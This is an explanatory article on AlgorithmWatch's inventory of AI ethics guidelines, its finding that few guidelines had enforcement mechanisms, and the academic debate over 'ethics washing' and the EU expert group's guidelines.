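# AlgorithmWatch's inventory of AI ethics guidelines and the "ethics washing" debate

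## The charge of ethics washing before the inventory, 2016 to April 2019

AlgorithmWatch is a non-profit organisation in Berlin that studies automated decision-making (ADM), its preferred term for systems that make or prepare decisions about people. In April 2019 it opened the AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory, a public list of AI ethics guidelines from around the world. These are published statements of principles for developing or using AI, issued by companies, governments, professional bodies, academics and civil society groups. The term does not include laws.

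Before AlgorithmWatch published its inventory in April 2019, critics were already accusing companies and governments of *ethics washing*, or using talk of ethics to look responsible and fend off criticism or regulation without changing their conduct. The first critics to make this accusation had no count of guidelines to draw on.

### The wave of guidelines

The Intercept (2019) lists announcements about AI ethics that several of the largest American technology companies made within little more than a year. Microsoft published ethical principles for AI in January 2018. In May, Facebook made a public commitment to ethical AI and announced a tool for finding bias. Google announced "responsible practices" for research and development in June, and in September IBM announced software that checks datasets and models for unwanted bias. In January 2019 Facebook gave $7.5 million for an AI ethics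 centre in Munich, and in March Amazon and the US National Science Foundation together committed $20 million to research on fairness in AI.

Governments were just as active. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the European Union's own expert group on AI, lists many of their efforts in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Denmark set up an expert group on data ethics in March 2018, the United Kingdom launched a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation that November, and the German parliament and the German government each appointed a commission. Finland invited companies to sign up publicly to ethical principles. Singapore, Japan, Canada and Dubai wrote principles into their national strategies, and international bodies such as the OECD and UNESCO began their own work.

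Suspicion grew partly because companies were writing rules that only they could enforce. Google's case made this suspicion public. In spring 2019 the company appointed an outside council on AI ethics, and thousands of employees called for the removal of one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Google disbanded the council little more than a week after forming it. MIT Technology Review reported a broader complaint from academics, civil society groups and senior technology staff that Google's AI principles were flexible enough to leave its growth plans unchanged, and that nobody had properly defined what would happen when the company broke them.

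### Where the terms come from

The term "ethics washing" is modelled on "whitewashing" and "greenwashing", and has a looser and a stricter sense. Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, uses it to mean appearing to take a worry about AI seriously and then dismissing it with "a meaningless kitemark". Smuha defines it more narrowly as substituting adherence to ethical principles for regulation, with the specific aim of avoiding binding law. A critic using Harcourt's sense only has to show that a guideline is empty, while one using Smuha's also needs evidence of what its backers were trying to achieve.

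The term "ethics washing" dates from at least 2016. Delacroix and Wagner (2021), in *Constructing a mutually supportive interface between ethics and regulation*, cite a report from that year by the Irish consultancy Castlebridge titled "New paradigm or ethics washing? An analysis of Facebook's ethics report". The internet law scholar Chris Marsden used the term in a talk in Cambridge on 29 May 2018. Ben Wagner, then an assistant professor at Vienna University of Economics and Business, credited that talk when he put "ethics-washing" in the title of an essay the same year. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger is commonly believed to have coined the term in 2019, and You On AI Field Guide's *Ethics Washing* credits him with it, but his use came almost three years after Castlebridge's. AI Myths also gives too late a date for the closely related "AI-ethics-washing", which it traces to the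 backlash of 2019.

The same essay also popularized the term *ethics shopping*, which means choosing the least constraining of the many available sets of principles. Wagner took the term from *Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and 'Autonomous' Systems* (2018), a statement by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission. The group had warned that a patchwork of regulation would encourage ethics shopping.

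### Wagner's essay of 2018

Wagner (2018) opens *Ethics as an escape from regulation* by saying that almost all the people who make technology policy agree that something must be done, but few can say what. He argues that ethics then seems a concrete option, and an easy one for governments that are unable or unwilling to legislate. He writes that "'ethics' is the new 'industry self-regulation'". Self-regulation means that an industry or company sets and polices its own rules.

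Wagner's first example is a remark at a conference, which DataEthics.eu's *Ethics Washing Is When Ethics is A Substitute for Regulation* identifies as the Conference on World Affairs in 2018. A member of the ethics team at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, repeatedly told the audience how ethically the company was acting. She took no responsibility for a scandal in which DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, and blamed the British government instead. Wagner sees a tension between ethical and legal action, in which a company can claim to act ethically while treating a breach of the law as someone else's responsibility.

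Wagner finds the same pattern in international policy, where he thinks people increasingly treat states as an obstacle. Microsoft had proposed an agency for attributing cyberattacks in which states would play a fairly small part, and the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had suggested leaving them out. Wagner warns that an ethical framework that offers to go beyond the law also gives its users an opportunity to ignore the law.

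Wagner's main case is the European Commission, which had announced that it would develop ethics guidelines for AI "on the basis of" the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. He asks why it did not simply call for those rights to be implemented in digital technology. In voluntary guidelines they become what he calls "potential fundamental rights", and a person has no legal recourse when a company violates them. The Commission had hinted at stricter regulation later, without specifying when or what it would contain. Wagner concludes that companies would probably have to violate the rights often and publicly before the Commission made them binding. The Charter itself stayed in force throughout, so his concern seems to be that officials and companies would come to regard the rights as optional.

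Wagner also objects to the choice of principles. The Commission meant to build on those of the European Group on Ethics, which included human dignity but left out freedom of assembly and cultural rights. The group also added sustainability, which he considers unrelated to fundamental rights.

Wagner does not reject ethics. He acknowledges that many people think long and hard about ethical frameworks for technology, and he holds that law and ethics can both improve behaviour, above all in the design of technology. His complaint concerns substitution. Bietti (a legal scholar) later gave the wholesale dismissal of ethics a name of its own in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), and it would be a mistake to read Wagner as an instance of it. He proposes a test that separates "thick" approaches, which deserve to be taken seriously, from "thin" ones, whether they speak the language of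 ethics or of human rights. A thick approach meets at least six criteria:

1. External participation: it engages all relevant stakeholders early and regularly.
2. Oversight: it provides a mechanism for external, independent oversight, which need not be public.
3. Transparency: it has transparent procedures that show why its makers took their decisions.
4. Justified standards: it keeps a stable, non-arbitrary list of standards and can plausibly justify preferring some values and rights to others.
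5. No substitution: it does not let ethics take the place of fundamental rights or human rights.
6. Relation to law: it states clearly how its commitments relate to existing law, and what happens when the two conflict.

None of the six criteria requires a penalty. The second comes closest to an enforcement mechanism, a means of detecting or sanctioning breaches. AlgorithmWatch later looked for such mechanisms in the guidelines it collected. Wagner judges that DeepMind and the Commission both fall short on many of the criteria, and he describes the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data privacy law, as close to a thick approach.

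The essay is five pages long, and Wagner calls it a provocation. It relies on a few telling cases and does not survey guidelines. He could not have cited AlgorithmWatch's inventory, which did not exist until the following year.

### The EU guidelines as a test case

In June 2018, the Commission set up its 52-member High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (HLEG). It asked the group for ethics guidelines for people who build and use AI, and for separate policy and investment recommendations for lawmakers. The group published a first draft of the guidelines on 18 December 2018, and more than 500 commenters responded within six weeks.

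Commenters disagreed about the draft. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2019), an American digital rights group, commended the experts for "affirming a rights-based approach". ITIF (2019), a technology policy institute in Washington, complained that the draft was too negative about AI. AlgorithmWatch and members of a Swiss research task force on big data criticised the draft's central concept in a comment titled "'Trustworthy AI' is not an appropriate framework". Smuha recalls that one objection to the term was that trust exists only between persons, so a machine cannot possess it. The experts replied in the final version that the term referred to the whole arrangement of people, organisations and technology around an AI system.

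Numerous commenters also thought that the draft failed to separate ethics from law, much as Wagner had feared, and some saw a hint of ethics washing in it. The draft had turned fundamental rights into maxims such as "do good" and "do no harm", which Delacroix and Wagner later described as watering those rights down. The HLEG asked a small "legal task force" to remove the confusion. The draft had combined rights, regulation and ethical principles in a single component of trustworthy AI, but the final text sets out three separate requirements, that AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. It also says that the guidelines are not meant to replace current or future regulation, or to deter it.

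A second dispute took place inside the group. *No red lines*, an article by the journalists Klöver and Fanta that AlgorithmWatch published in English translation, reconstructs it from interviews with members. Metzinger, who belonged to the HLEG, and Urs Bergmann of the online retailer Zalando were responsible for defining "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that conceal what they are. Industry representatives then pressed to have the term "red lines" removed. The final guidelines of 8 April 2019 contain neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" and use "concerns" and "tensions" instead.

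The group's make-up makes the story somewhat more credible. By Klöver and Fanta's count, 23 of the 52 experts came from companies and three more from industry associations, compared with four ethics specialists and ten representatives of consumer and civil rights organisations. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, also a member, named the head of the lobby group Digitaleurope as a driving force behind the deletion. The lobby group's head declined to comment, so the published account comes from the side that opposed the deletion.

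The group also cut a section on long-term risks, such as machines that might develop consciousness or a morality of their own. The resistance here came not from industry but from two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, who had threatened to leave the group if the section stayed. Smuha confirms that divisions on this question often did not follow interest-group lines.

Metzinger criticised the guidelines in the newspaper Der Tagesspiegel in the week they were published. The standfirst of his article, *Ethics washing made in Europe*, presents them as a case of "ethical white-washing". In extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre as *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he calls trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" and the text "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". He argues that industry cultivates ethical debates "to buy time" and so to prevent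 or delay effective regulation, an explanation that Häggström (2019) quotes at more length in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Yet Metzinger also called the guidelines the best in the world on their subject and praised their legal anchoring in European values as "excellent". He wanted binding rules and a debate led by universities and civil society.

Metzinger's claim that the document contains no non-negotiable principles goes too far. Smuha quotes a passage from the final text stating that certain fundamental rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and cannot be subject to balancing. The guidelines also say that nobody should develop or use a system in a form for which no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. The subjects of several red lines, including covert AI, the tracking of individuals and lethal autonomous weapons, remain in a list of critical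 concerns. Metzinger still lost something real, because a general limit leaves each developer to decide whether a system crosses it, while a named prohibition would not.

Smuha argues that critics of the voluntary format were addressing the wrong body, because the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines and expert groups have no power to make law. She regards law and ethics as "both necessary, neither sufficient", and adds that many EU laws already applied to AI and that the Commission had never promised to refrain from new ones. On industry's influence, she argues that the group adopted its text by consensus, which prevented any one interest from imposing its views, and that every member had the right to publish a dissent. Neither Metzinger nor any other member published one.

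The point about consensus is weaker than it looks, because a rule that stops industry from inserting what it likes also makes it easier for industry to keep out what it dislikes, especially when it holds half the seats. Smuha's best evidence is the group's second document, published on 26 June 2019, in which the same experts called for lawmakers to explore binding regulation of the critical concerns and to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and advance oversight for AI systems with a significant impact on people's lives. In April, *Laying down the law on AI* by Access Now, a digital rights organisation with a member in the HLEG, had similarly supported the guidelines only as a first step.

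The guidelines did not prevent legislation, since the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. It is harder to establish whether they delayed it. Klöver and Fanta report that the HLEG paused its discussion of laws in November 2018 because it feared missing the deadline for the guidelines. The pause suited companies that were in no hurry for binding rules, but the group still delivered its recommendations in June 2019, the month the Commission had set.

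## What the inventory counted and found, 2019 to 2024

The critics of 2018 and early 2019 argued from single cases, such as Google's short-lived council and the red lines that the European Commission's expert group dropped. AlgorithmWatch's inventory made it possible to examine how common the problem was. Between April 2019 and April 2020, the organisation published several counts, each drawn from a longer list than the one before, and each time found that very few guidelines included any means of enforcement.

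### The counts of 2019

In a short notice, *Launch of our 'AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory'*, AlgorithmWatch called the first version a starting point and asked readers to submit whatever it had missed. AlgorithmWatch reported on the project page that all the first documents contained similar principles on transparency, equality, accountability and safety, and that all but about ten of those with a date came from 2018 or 2019. Coalitions and universities had written most of the documents and then invited companies and individuals to sign. Only a few companies had written their own. The texts consisted largely of statements such as "we will ensure our data sets are not biased", with little on how anyone would do that. Almost all were voluntary commitments, and AlgorithmWatch found that "only three or four examples" indicated an oversight or enforcement mechanism.

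AlgorithmWatch saw some value in such promises, because employees, advocacy groups and academics can try to hold an organisation to what it has said in public. But if an organisation commits to guidelines without setting up a governance mechanism, AlgorithmWatch thought it "certainly justified to assume they are mere window-dressing", and it placed the burden of proof on the organisation. This was a presumption, since AlgorithmWatch had read the documents but had not investigated whether the signatories kept their word.

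In May 2019, Veronika Thiel began a systematic search for AI ethics guidelines on behalf of AlgorithmWatch. An interim review later that year covered 83 entries. AlgorithmWatch found that some made substantial contributions, but that many lacked substance and few had oversight mechanisms.

By October the list had grown to 109 entries from 95 organisations. Thiel described the results in a German computing journal, in an article titled *Viel Lärm um Wenig* ("Much ado about little", 2020). She first asked which documents ought to have an enforcement mechanism. She judged that 54 of the 95 organisations (the companies, governments, industry associations and professional associations) might be able to impose binding requirements. The others can only make demands. For example, an international conference of data protection commissioners can call on companies to behave in a certain way, but it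 has no membership or licence to withdraw if they refuse.

Thiel then looked at the type of text each organisation had issued. She reasoned that self-commitments and oaths should come with some form of monitoring, while principles and guidelines are closer to declarations of intent. By that standard, 32 entries should have had a monitoring mechanism. Three clearly did, four mentioned an oversight structure without making its authority clear, and 25 had none. Including the four unclear cases, 22% of the 32 had a mechanism, or 6% of all 109 entries. For another 12 entries, mostly from companies and industry associations, she could not tell whether the text was binding.

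These numbers led Thiel to suspect that companies were producing empty words, and she cited Apple as an example. Apple belonged to the Partnership on AI, an industry-led body whose members commit to working to protect people's privacy. Apple employees nevertheless listened to users' requests to the voice assistant Siri for quality control, and according to Thiel, the company stopped only when threatened with a class action. Apple ignored a commitment that nobody was enforcing, though one case cannot show how companies behave in general.

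### The upgrade of April 2020

On 28 April 2020 AlgorithmWatch relaunched the inventory with new categories and a search function. *In the realm of paper tigers* (Haas and Gießler, 2020) reported that only ten of more than 160 documents, about 6%, had practical enforcement mechanisms. This later became the inventory's best-known result. Thiel had found the same share six months earlier, although she used a different test and counted partial mechanisms.

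Leonard Haas and Sebastian Gießler also found that most of the guidelines were vague. Many listed principles without a clear idea of how to apply them, and many were labelled an orientation aid or a proposal, which played down their scope. Companies, governments and civil society had contributed roughly equal numbers of documents, but companies relied heavily on voluntary commitments, while state bodies mainly made recommendations to public administrations. The vast majority of the documents came from Europe and the United States, and the global South was poorly represented.

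Haas and Gießler cited the IEEE's long and detailed guidance on ethical design as a prominent example of a guideline without effect. The IEEE is the world's largest professional association of engineers. Haas and Gießler said that many engineers at Facebook, Google and Twitter were members, but that the companies did not implement the guidance.

Haas and Gießler end the article by asking whether guidelines that nobody can apply or enforce are "more harmful than having no ethical guidelines at all". They offer no evidence that such guidelines are more harmful. Showing harm would require finding that a guideline had displaced something better, such as a law or a stricter internal rule, and a list of documents does not contain that information. In their background essay for the inventory, published by AlgorithmWatch, they instead warn against underestimating the influence of guidelines on research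 and development, because these documents shape what people expect of a technology. They note that companies and institutions had begun to discuss algorithmic bias almost by default when introducing AI systems. The two positions are compatible if guidelines change what people talk about more readily than what they do, but the inventory could not be used to test that either.

### How AlgorithmWatch classified the documents

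AlgorithmWatch built the inventory without dedicated funding, from its own searches and from documents that readers submitted. Thiel, Haas and Gießler evaluated the submissions. Haas and Gießler classified the documents by whether the issuing organisation had the means and processes to ensure compliance, and stressed that the categories do not measure the quality of the ethical positions.

The table gives the three categories with one entry for each. The totals come from a breakdown of the database in *Ethical Frameworks*, a September 2022 post on the website of netidee, an Austrian funding programme.

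| Category | Definition | Example | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding agreement | The issuer has the means to sanction breaches | ADEL (France, 2018) | 8 |
| Voluntary commitment | The issuer clearly agrees to comply but specifies no consequences | Deutsche Telekom, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (Germany, 2018) | 44 |
| Recommendation | The text addresses other actors, or demands measures that the issuer cannot implement itself | Accenture, *Universal Principles of Data Ethics* (United States, 2016) | 115 |

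All three examples come from the private sector, so the type of organisation does not determine the category. Deutsche Telekom's guidelines contain promises about its own behaviour but no stated penalty for breaking them. The consultancy Accenture offers principles for others to use and makes no promise that it could be accused of breaking. Haas and Gießler tagged ADEL as a binding agreement, which means they thought its issuer could act against breaches. The definition of a binding agreement covers several ways of doing so, including revocable certificates and ethics boards or ombudspersons that can at least question a company's decision. The database records each document's category but not which of these mechanisms led to it.

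AlgorithmWatch left adopted laws out of the inventory. It argued that laws are binding by definition, so including them would make the categories redundant, and that comparing a company's guidelines with a law would not be useful. It did include documents that had accompanied or influenced legislation.

### Ten binding documents or eight

The reported ten does not match the database. In its online list, AlgorithmWatch gives the tag "binding agreement" to only eight entries:

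- ADEL
- the Association for Computing Machinery's statement on algorithmic transparency and accountability
- Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council
- the Canadian government's Directive on Automated Decision-Making
- an advisory statement on research ethics from the National Research Council Canada
- the principles of an organisation called reputable AI
- the principles of the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica
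- the White House's guidance on regulating AI applications

The netidee post also gives the figure as eight. AlgorithmWatch does not explain the difference. Haas and Gießler may have counted enforcement mechanisms separately from the tags, or somebody may have reclassified two entries after the article appeared.

The total also varies between pages of the inventory, which AlgorithmWatch says it last updated in April 2020. The front page gives 167 guidelines, and the page explaining the method gives 173. These differences in the counts don't change the proportion much, since eight of 167 is just under 5% and ten of 160 is just over 6%.

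Some individual tags are more troubling. The inventory still listed Google's council as one of the few binding agreements in the world a year after the company had disbanded it. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists, is a less clear case. In October 2019, Thiel found no public sign of a mechanism behind its statement and listed its status as unknown. The database entry has two more links, so her colleagues may have found evidence that she had not seen. With so few binding entries, one or two doubtful tags noticeably change the result.

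### What pulls the figure down

Several features of the method lower the share of enforceable documents, regardless of how sincere their writers were. The most obvious is that the inventory excludes laws. This makes sense for a study of ethics guidelines, but it means that the 6% is the enforceable share of what remains after the most enforceable texts are removed. A company that issued an unenforceable guideline in 2019 was still subject to data protection and anti-discrimination law, and the inventory does not measure how well those laws worked.

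Recommendations have a larger effect, because they make up 69% of the database. A trade union or expert panel that publishes demands has no power to punish a company for ignoring them, so it makes little sense to fault it for that. Without the recommendations, eight of the remaining 52 entries, or about 15%, are binding. Thiel's narrower comparison gives a similar range, from 9% if only clear mechanisms count to 22% if partial ones count as well.

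Removing all recommendations from the count, however, also removes some of the behaviour that critics were complaining about. Google, IBM and Microsoft all have entries tagged as recommendations, and each could have turned its advice into an internal rule with consequences. An organisation that wants to avoid obligations has good reason to publish an "orientation aid" instead of a commitment. A fair reading is that most organisations able to bind themselves had not done so in these documents, but that the 6% figure makes binding commitments look rarer among them than they were.

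The list also includes items that are hardly guidelines, such as a New York Times piece titled "Seeking Ground Rules for A.I." and a research agenda from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The Internet Society's policy paper on machine learning appears twice, as does a French strategy report. These entries raise the total but could not raise the number of guidelines with enforcement mechanisms.

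Language skills and volunteers also shaped the sample. AlgorithmWatch acknowledged at the launch that it was probably missing guidelines because of its "lack of language skills". At least 17 entries carry the tag "Germany", including texts from two trade union organisations and a price comparison website, whereas the tag "China" appears on the Beijing AI Principles and a paper from a United Nations University institute. These counts are not a reliable measure of the ratio of German to Chinese activity. The general dominance of wealthy countries is more credible, because a larger American database, built by different people, also shows it.

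Finally, Haas and Gießler classified the guidelines by their text, which is an unreliable guide to conduct. Google's council shows that a mechanism can exist on paper after it has ceased to exist in practice. Reading only the text can also miss outside pressure to comply. *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem in AI* (Marchant, 2021) gives the example of stem cell research, where scientists who want to publish in leading journals must show that they follow agreed standards. Insurers can refuse to cover a company that ignores a guideline, and courts can treat an established industry principle as the standard of care.

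### A larger database with a higher share

Gary Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez of Arizona State University released a much larger collection in 2021. It covers *soft law*, meaning programmes that create substantial expectations but that governments cannot directly enforce. Their paper *How soft law is used in AI governance* reports 634 such programmes from 2001 to 2019, about 90% of them from the last three years. About 30% publicly mentioned enforcement or implementation mechanisms, roughly five times the share AlgorithmWatch had reported.

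Much of the gap probably comes from how the two projects defined a mechanism, since they covered much the same years and both excluded hard law. AlgorithmWatch required the means to sanction breaches, while the Arizona researchers also counted ways of putting a programme into practice. *Soft law 2.0*, an article about the Arizona database, lists staff training, internal procedures, indicators, budgets, committees and "champions" who promote an issue within an organisation, alongside verification by third parties. A company that trains its engineers in its AI principles but imposes no consequences for ignoring them could therefore be recorded as having a mechanism in the Arizona database but not in AlgorithmWatch's inventory.

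The Arizona collection also contained a wider range of programmes. Only 158 of the 634, about a quarter, were sets of principles. More than half were recommendations or strategies, but it also included 60 standards and 16 certification or voluntary programmes, which are more likely to come with checks. We can't tell how much of the difference comes from the definition and how much from the mix of programmes without applying both definitions to the same documents.

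Even by the looser test, about two-thirds of the programmes had no public mechanism for delivering on their promises, which supports AlgorithmWatch's main observation. The researchers drew a different conclusion, proposing that soft law include both incentives and such mechanisms from the start. They warned that programmes without them could look like props for ethics washing. Marchant thought legislation would take too long, noting that the United States still had no law specific to nanotechnology 15 years after people began insisting on one.

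*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses a different test of enforceability. It classifies individual provisions and counts a "should" as enforceable soft law if the issuing body has enforcement powers. Only 32 recommendations passed, or 8% of all positive provisions in the collection. This percentage is not comparable with AlgorithmWatch's, which refers to whole documents. Haas and Gießler made a debatable choice when they tagged texts by the British, French and Norwegian data protection authorities as recommendations. These authorities can penalise companies under data protection law, so a company has more reason to follow their advice than a think tank's. Under the 2026 rule, at least some of that advice might count as enforceable.

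### Closure in April 2024

AlgorithmWatch stopped accepting submissions in April 2024. It said it had built the inventory with its own resources and could no longer maintain it, and that efforts to crowdsource the work had failed. The database remains online as an archive.

In practice, AlgorithmWatch had stopped adding to the inventory four years earlier, after the April 2020 update. The entry for the Commission's expert group still refers to its draft guidelines, although the final version had appeared a year before that update. The list includes no guidelines that companies and governments wrote after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and AlgorithmWatch never repeated its count for them. The figure of ten in more than 160 therefore describes only the documents that one small team had collected and classified by the spring of 2020, and does not show whether later guidelines are easier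 or harder to enforce.

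## How researchers and policy bodies used the findings, 2019 to 2026

Researchers were already using the inventory in 2019, and some kept citing it after AlgorithmWatch stopped updating it. Some used it to find guidelines or show how many there were, and others repeated AlgorithmWatch's view that most of them have no force. Several critics went further and argued that companies use guidelines to avoid regulation, which the inventory alone could not establish.

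### What researchers took from the inventory

Hagendorff (2020), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, collected major guidelines through databases such as Google Scholar, then went through AlgorithmWatch's inventory "to check whether I missed relevant guidelines". He found three more that met his criteria and compared 22 in all. His article appeared in February 2020, two months before AlgorithmWatch published its figure of ten enforceable documents, so his doubts about guidelines do not rest on that figure.

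*Against Ethical AI* (McMillan and Brown, 2019) lists the inventory among its references. The paper starts from the EU's ethics guidelines and the responses to them, and discusses how academics as well as companies are sometimes complicit in ethics washing. It also warns that developing guidelines can dilute people's rights in practice, a concern Wagner had raised a year earlier.

Morley, Elhalal and colleagues (2021) used only the size of the inventory in *Ethics as a service*, writing that, according to AlgorithmWatch, "there are now more than 160 documents in existence". This is slightly wrong, because AlgorithmWatch had counted the documents it had collected and assumed that it was missing others. The paper cites the number as background to its main subject, how developers can turn abstract principles into design decisions. It also suggests that influential companies may be using ethics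 to keep AI self-regulated and delay legislation, but cites other authors for this.

Cole and colleagues (2022) relied on the finding about enforcement in *Politics by Automatic Means?*. Citing Thiel's 2019 review, they write that most guidelines are "non-binding, and they operate on an opt-in basis". They infer that companies can congratulate themselves on their good intentions without having to act on them. They also repeat the numbers for the database's three categories but give a total that is six more than their sum, an inconsistency they seem to have copied from AlgorithmWatch's pages.

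The researchers' main complaint is that the guidelines cover people as citizens and consumers but rarely as workers. The paper belongs to an Oxford project on fair working conditions supported by the Global Partnership on AI, an international initiative founded by governments. The inventory was therefore used in work fairly close to a policy body, but only as background to standards that the researchers drafted themselves.

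Delacroix and Wagner report that "one author" had described the world of AI ethics as the "realm of paper tigers", the title that Haas and Gießler gave their article about the inventory. They cite the article alongside several academic reviews to show that ethical approaches to governance had spread while regulatory frameworks were generally lacking. They do not explain the classification behind the phrase.

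### Bietti on ethics washing and ethics bashing

In their background essay for the inventory, Haas and Gießler quote a draft of Bietti's paper dated 1 December 2019, which opens with the claim that the word "ethics" is "under siege" in technology policy. Bietti later published the paper in a 2020 conference version and a longer version in a journal's special issue, *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021). Neither version cites the inventory. The longer one cites a Harvard survey by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues on the spread of AI principles.

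Bietti distinguishes the ethical language companies use from moral philosophy, the discipline that examines questions of value. She uses moral philosophy to judge what companies do in the name of ethics, and raises three objections.

Bietti argues first that corporate ethics has little instrumental value because it does little good for people outside the company. Ethics boards and in-house philosophers depend on the company for money and on senior managers for approval, so their advice tends to stay within the existing business model. Apple forbade its philosopher in residence, Joshua Cohen, to make public appearances, and Microsoft's AI ethics board did not disclose the reasons for its decisions. Bietti adds that IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition in June 2020 because of political pressure after the death of George Floyd, not because of its internal ethics process.

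Her second objection concerns intrinsic value, the worth that moral inquiry has when people pursue it for the sake of truth or justice. She bases this objection on how far the people involved can take their questions rather than on their motives, and many of them hope to do some good. Suppose an ethics board learns that a facial recognition system identifies white people more accurately than black people. The board can recommend fixing the error, but a serious inquiry would also ask whether the police should use the system at all. If the company rules out that question, Bietti thinks the exercise loses much of its worth.

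The third objection applies even when a company's ethics work is sincere and does some good. Bietti argues that such work can mislead the public into believing that a contested practice has become acceptable, and can make alternatives harder to imagine. Her example is Facebook's Oversight Board, a group of outside experts that rules on disputed posts. She grants that the board may make moderation more transparent, but she thinks it also helps shield Facebook from courts and legislators and draws attention away from the algorithms that choose what users see.

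These objections work better as a warning than as a general finding. Bietti argues from a handful of prominent cases and acknowledges that some companies do try to keep their ethical work independent. In one of her own examples, the ethics board of Axon, which makes equipment for the police, recognised that facial recognition needed public oversight, which shows that a company's own board can call for outside control.

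Bietti's standard is also stricter than AlgorithmWatch's. AlgorithmWatch accepted an ethics board that could only question a company's decisions. Bietti asks whether a board can constrain what a company does for profit, and whether it depends on the company's money. Some of the few corporate guidelines that met AlgorithmWatch's standard might therefore fail hers.

The other half of her paper is about critics who respond to ethics washing by dismissing ethics altogether. She calls this ethics bashing and finds three mistakes in it:

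- **Separating ethics from law.** Bietti attributes this to the lawyer Paul Nemitz, who asks which challenges of AI can be left to ethics and which need enforceable rules. Following the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, she replies that nobody can write, interpret or apply a law without making moral judgements.
- **Equating ethics with self-interested politics.** Critics take the corporate version of ethics at face value and then reject the whole subject because of it.
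- **Setting ethics against justice.** Some critics treat ethics as a narrow matter of individual conduct or product design. Bietti argues that any meaningful ethics has to deal with structural inequality as well.

Bietti argues that critics of ethics washing are already making moral claims, since anyone who says that companies act wrongly when they use ethics as a façade needs some account of what would be right. Moving from ethics to law does not remove that need, because legislatures also have to choose between moral positions. She gives the example of surveillance, which people oppose for different reasons. Someone who objects to the discrimination it causes may accept rules that reduce the harm, while someone who thinks it denies people respect may want to ban it.

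Bietti is a little unfair to Nemitz. A person can accept that laws embody moral choices and still ask which rules need to be enforced with courts and fines. AlgorithmWatch's categories address that practical question. Asking it isn't ethics bashing, since a guideline can contain good moral reasoning and still lack any means of enforcement.

### From missing enforcement to avoided regulation

To show that guidelines serve as a substitute for regulation, a critic needs evidence that companies published them to avoid laws, or that the guidelines delayed or weakened laws. A count of enforcement mechanisms provides neither, because people can make unenforced promises out of cynicism or naivety.

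Some of the most confident statements about motive come with little evidence. Delacroix and Wagner write that the true purpose of ethics boards and guidelines is "political, not ethical", and that they succeed if they prevent or weaken legal regulation. Hagendorff argues that the AI industry's guidelines suggest to legislators that self-governance is enough, and that efforts to create binding law are "continuously discouraged" as a result. Neither passage gives an example of a legislator who changed position because of a guideline.

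Some testimony concerns motive. Bietti repeats a remark by the digital rights campaigner Javier Ruiz that much of the debate on data ethics is really about how to avoid regulation. Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, cites Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab and described the field as strategically aligned with Silicon Valley's efforts to avoid legally enforceable restrictions. These accounts are more relevant than a count because they concern people's intentions, but they come from critics of the industry.

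In their essay for the inventory, Haas and Gießler cite a 2019 study by Ustek-Spilda and colleagues of people who develop internet-connected devices. Some saw ethical principles as an obstacle to innovation, and others treated them as part of corporate compliance. A third group, the idealists, thought building ethics into their products gave them a market advantage. If developers' attitudes differ this much, a single motive probably does not explain all the guidelines companies have published.

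The companies' public statements about regulation are hard to interpret. Delacroix and Wagner note that even Facebook and Microsoft had called for more of it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they used ethics simply to avoid it. Hagendorff is unimpressed by such calls and describes Google's as "relatively vague and superficial". The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen, writing in *Technology Ethics in Action*, shows how a company can benefit from supporting a law. When activists demanded bans on facial recognition, Microsoft endorsed federal regulation instead. Its chief legal officer, Brad Smith, compared a ban to using a "meat cleaver" when the problem needed a "scalpel". Viljoen argues that this position let Microsoft look responsible while it continued to develop the technology. On her account, industry can capture law as easily as ethics, so replacing guidelines with legislation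 would not by itself solve the problem.

Ben Green, who edited the special issue, makes a more cautious claim that fits the evidence better. He calls technology ethics in practice "vague and toothless" and argues that it *enables* ethics washing, because companies can label themselves ethical without substantially changing what they do. AlgorithmWatch's findings support this. If most published guidelines carry no consequences, a company that wants to look responsible can issue another one and face little penalty for ignoring it. The findings do not show how many companies did this, or whether it weakened any law.

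### Are unenforced guidelines useless?

Munn draws the harshest conclusion from the lack of enforcement. He argues that AI principles are meaningless because terms such as "fairness" and "privacy" have no agreed content, isolated because the technology industry and engineering education largely ignore ethics, and toothless because breaking them has no consequences. He shows how many principles there are by citing a list of more than 80 on the website AI Ethicist. His evidence on enforcement comes from Hagendorff's comparison of 22 guidelines, three of which Hagendorff found through AlgorithmWatch.

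Munn also cites evidence about behaviour, which an inventory of texts cannot provide. McNamara and colleagues found in an experiment that software engineering students and professional developers who were told to consider the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics made much the same decisions as a control group. Vakkuri and colleagues interviewed people at five companies developing AI. All of them said ethics was important, but all answered no when asked whether their development practices took it into account. Five companies is a small sample, but the two studies suggest that reading or endorsing principles does little to change how people work.

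AlgorithmWatch had tagged another ACM document, its statement on algorithmic transparency, as binding. Delacroix and Wagner examined the ACM's code, which describes violations as "inconsistent with membership". They found that neither the code nor its enforcement procedures make clear whether the association would expel anyone. The formal power to punish members may have little effect if they have no reason to expect it to be used.

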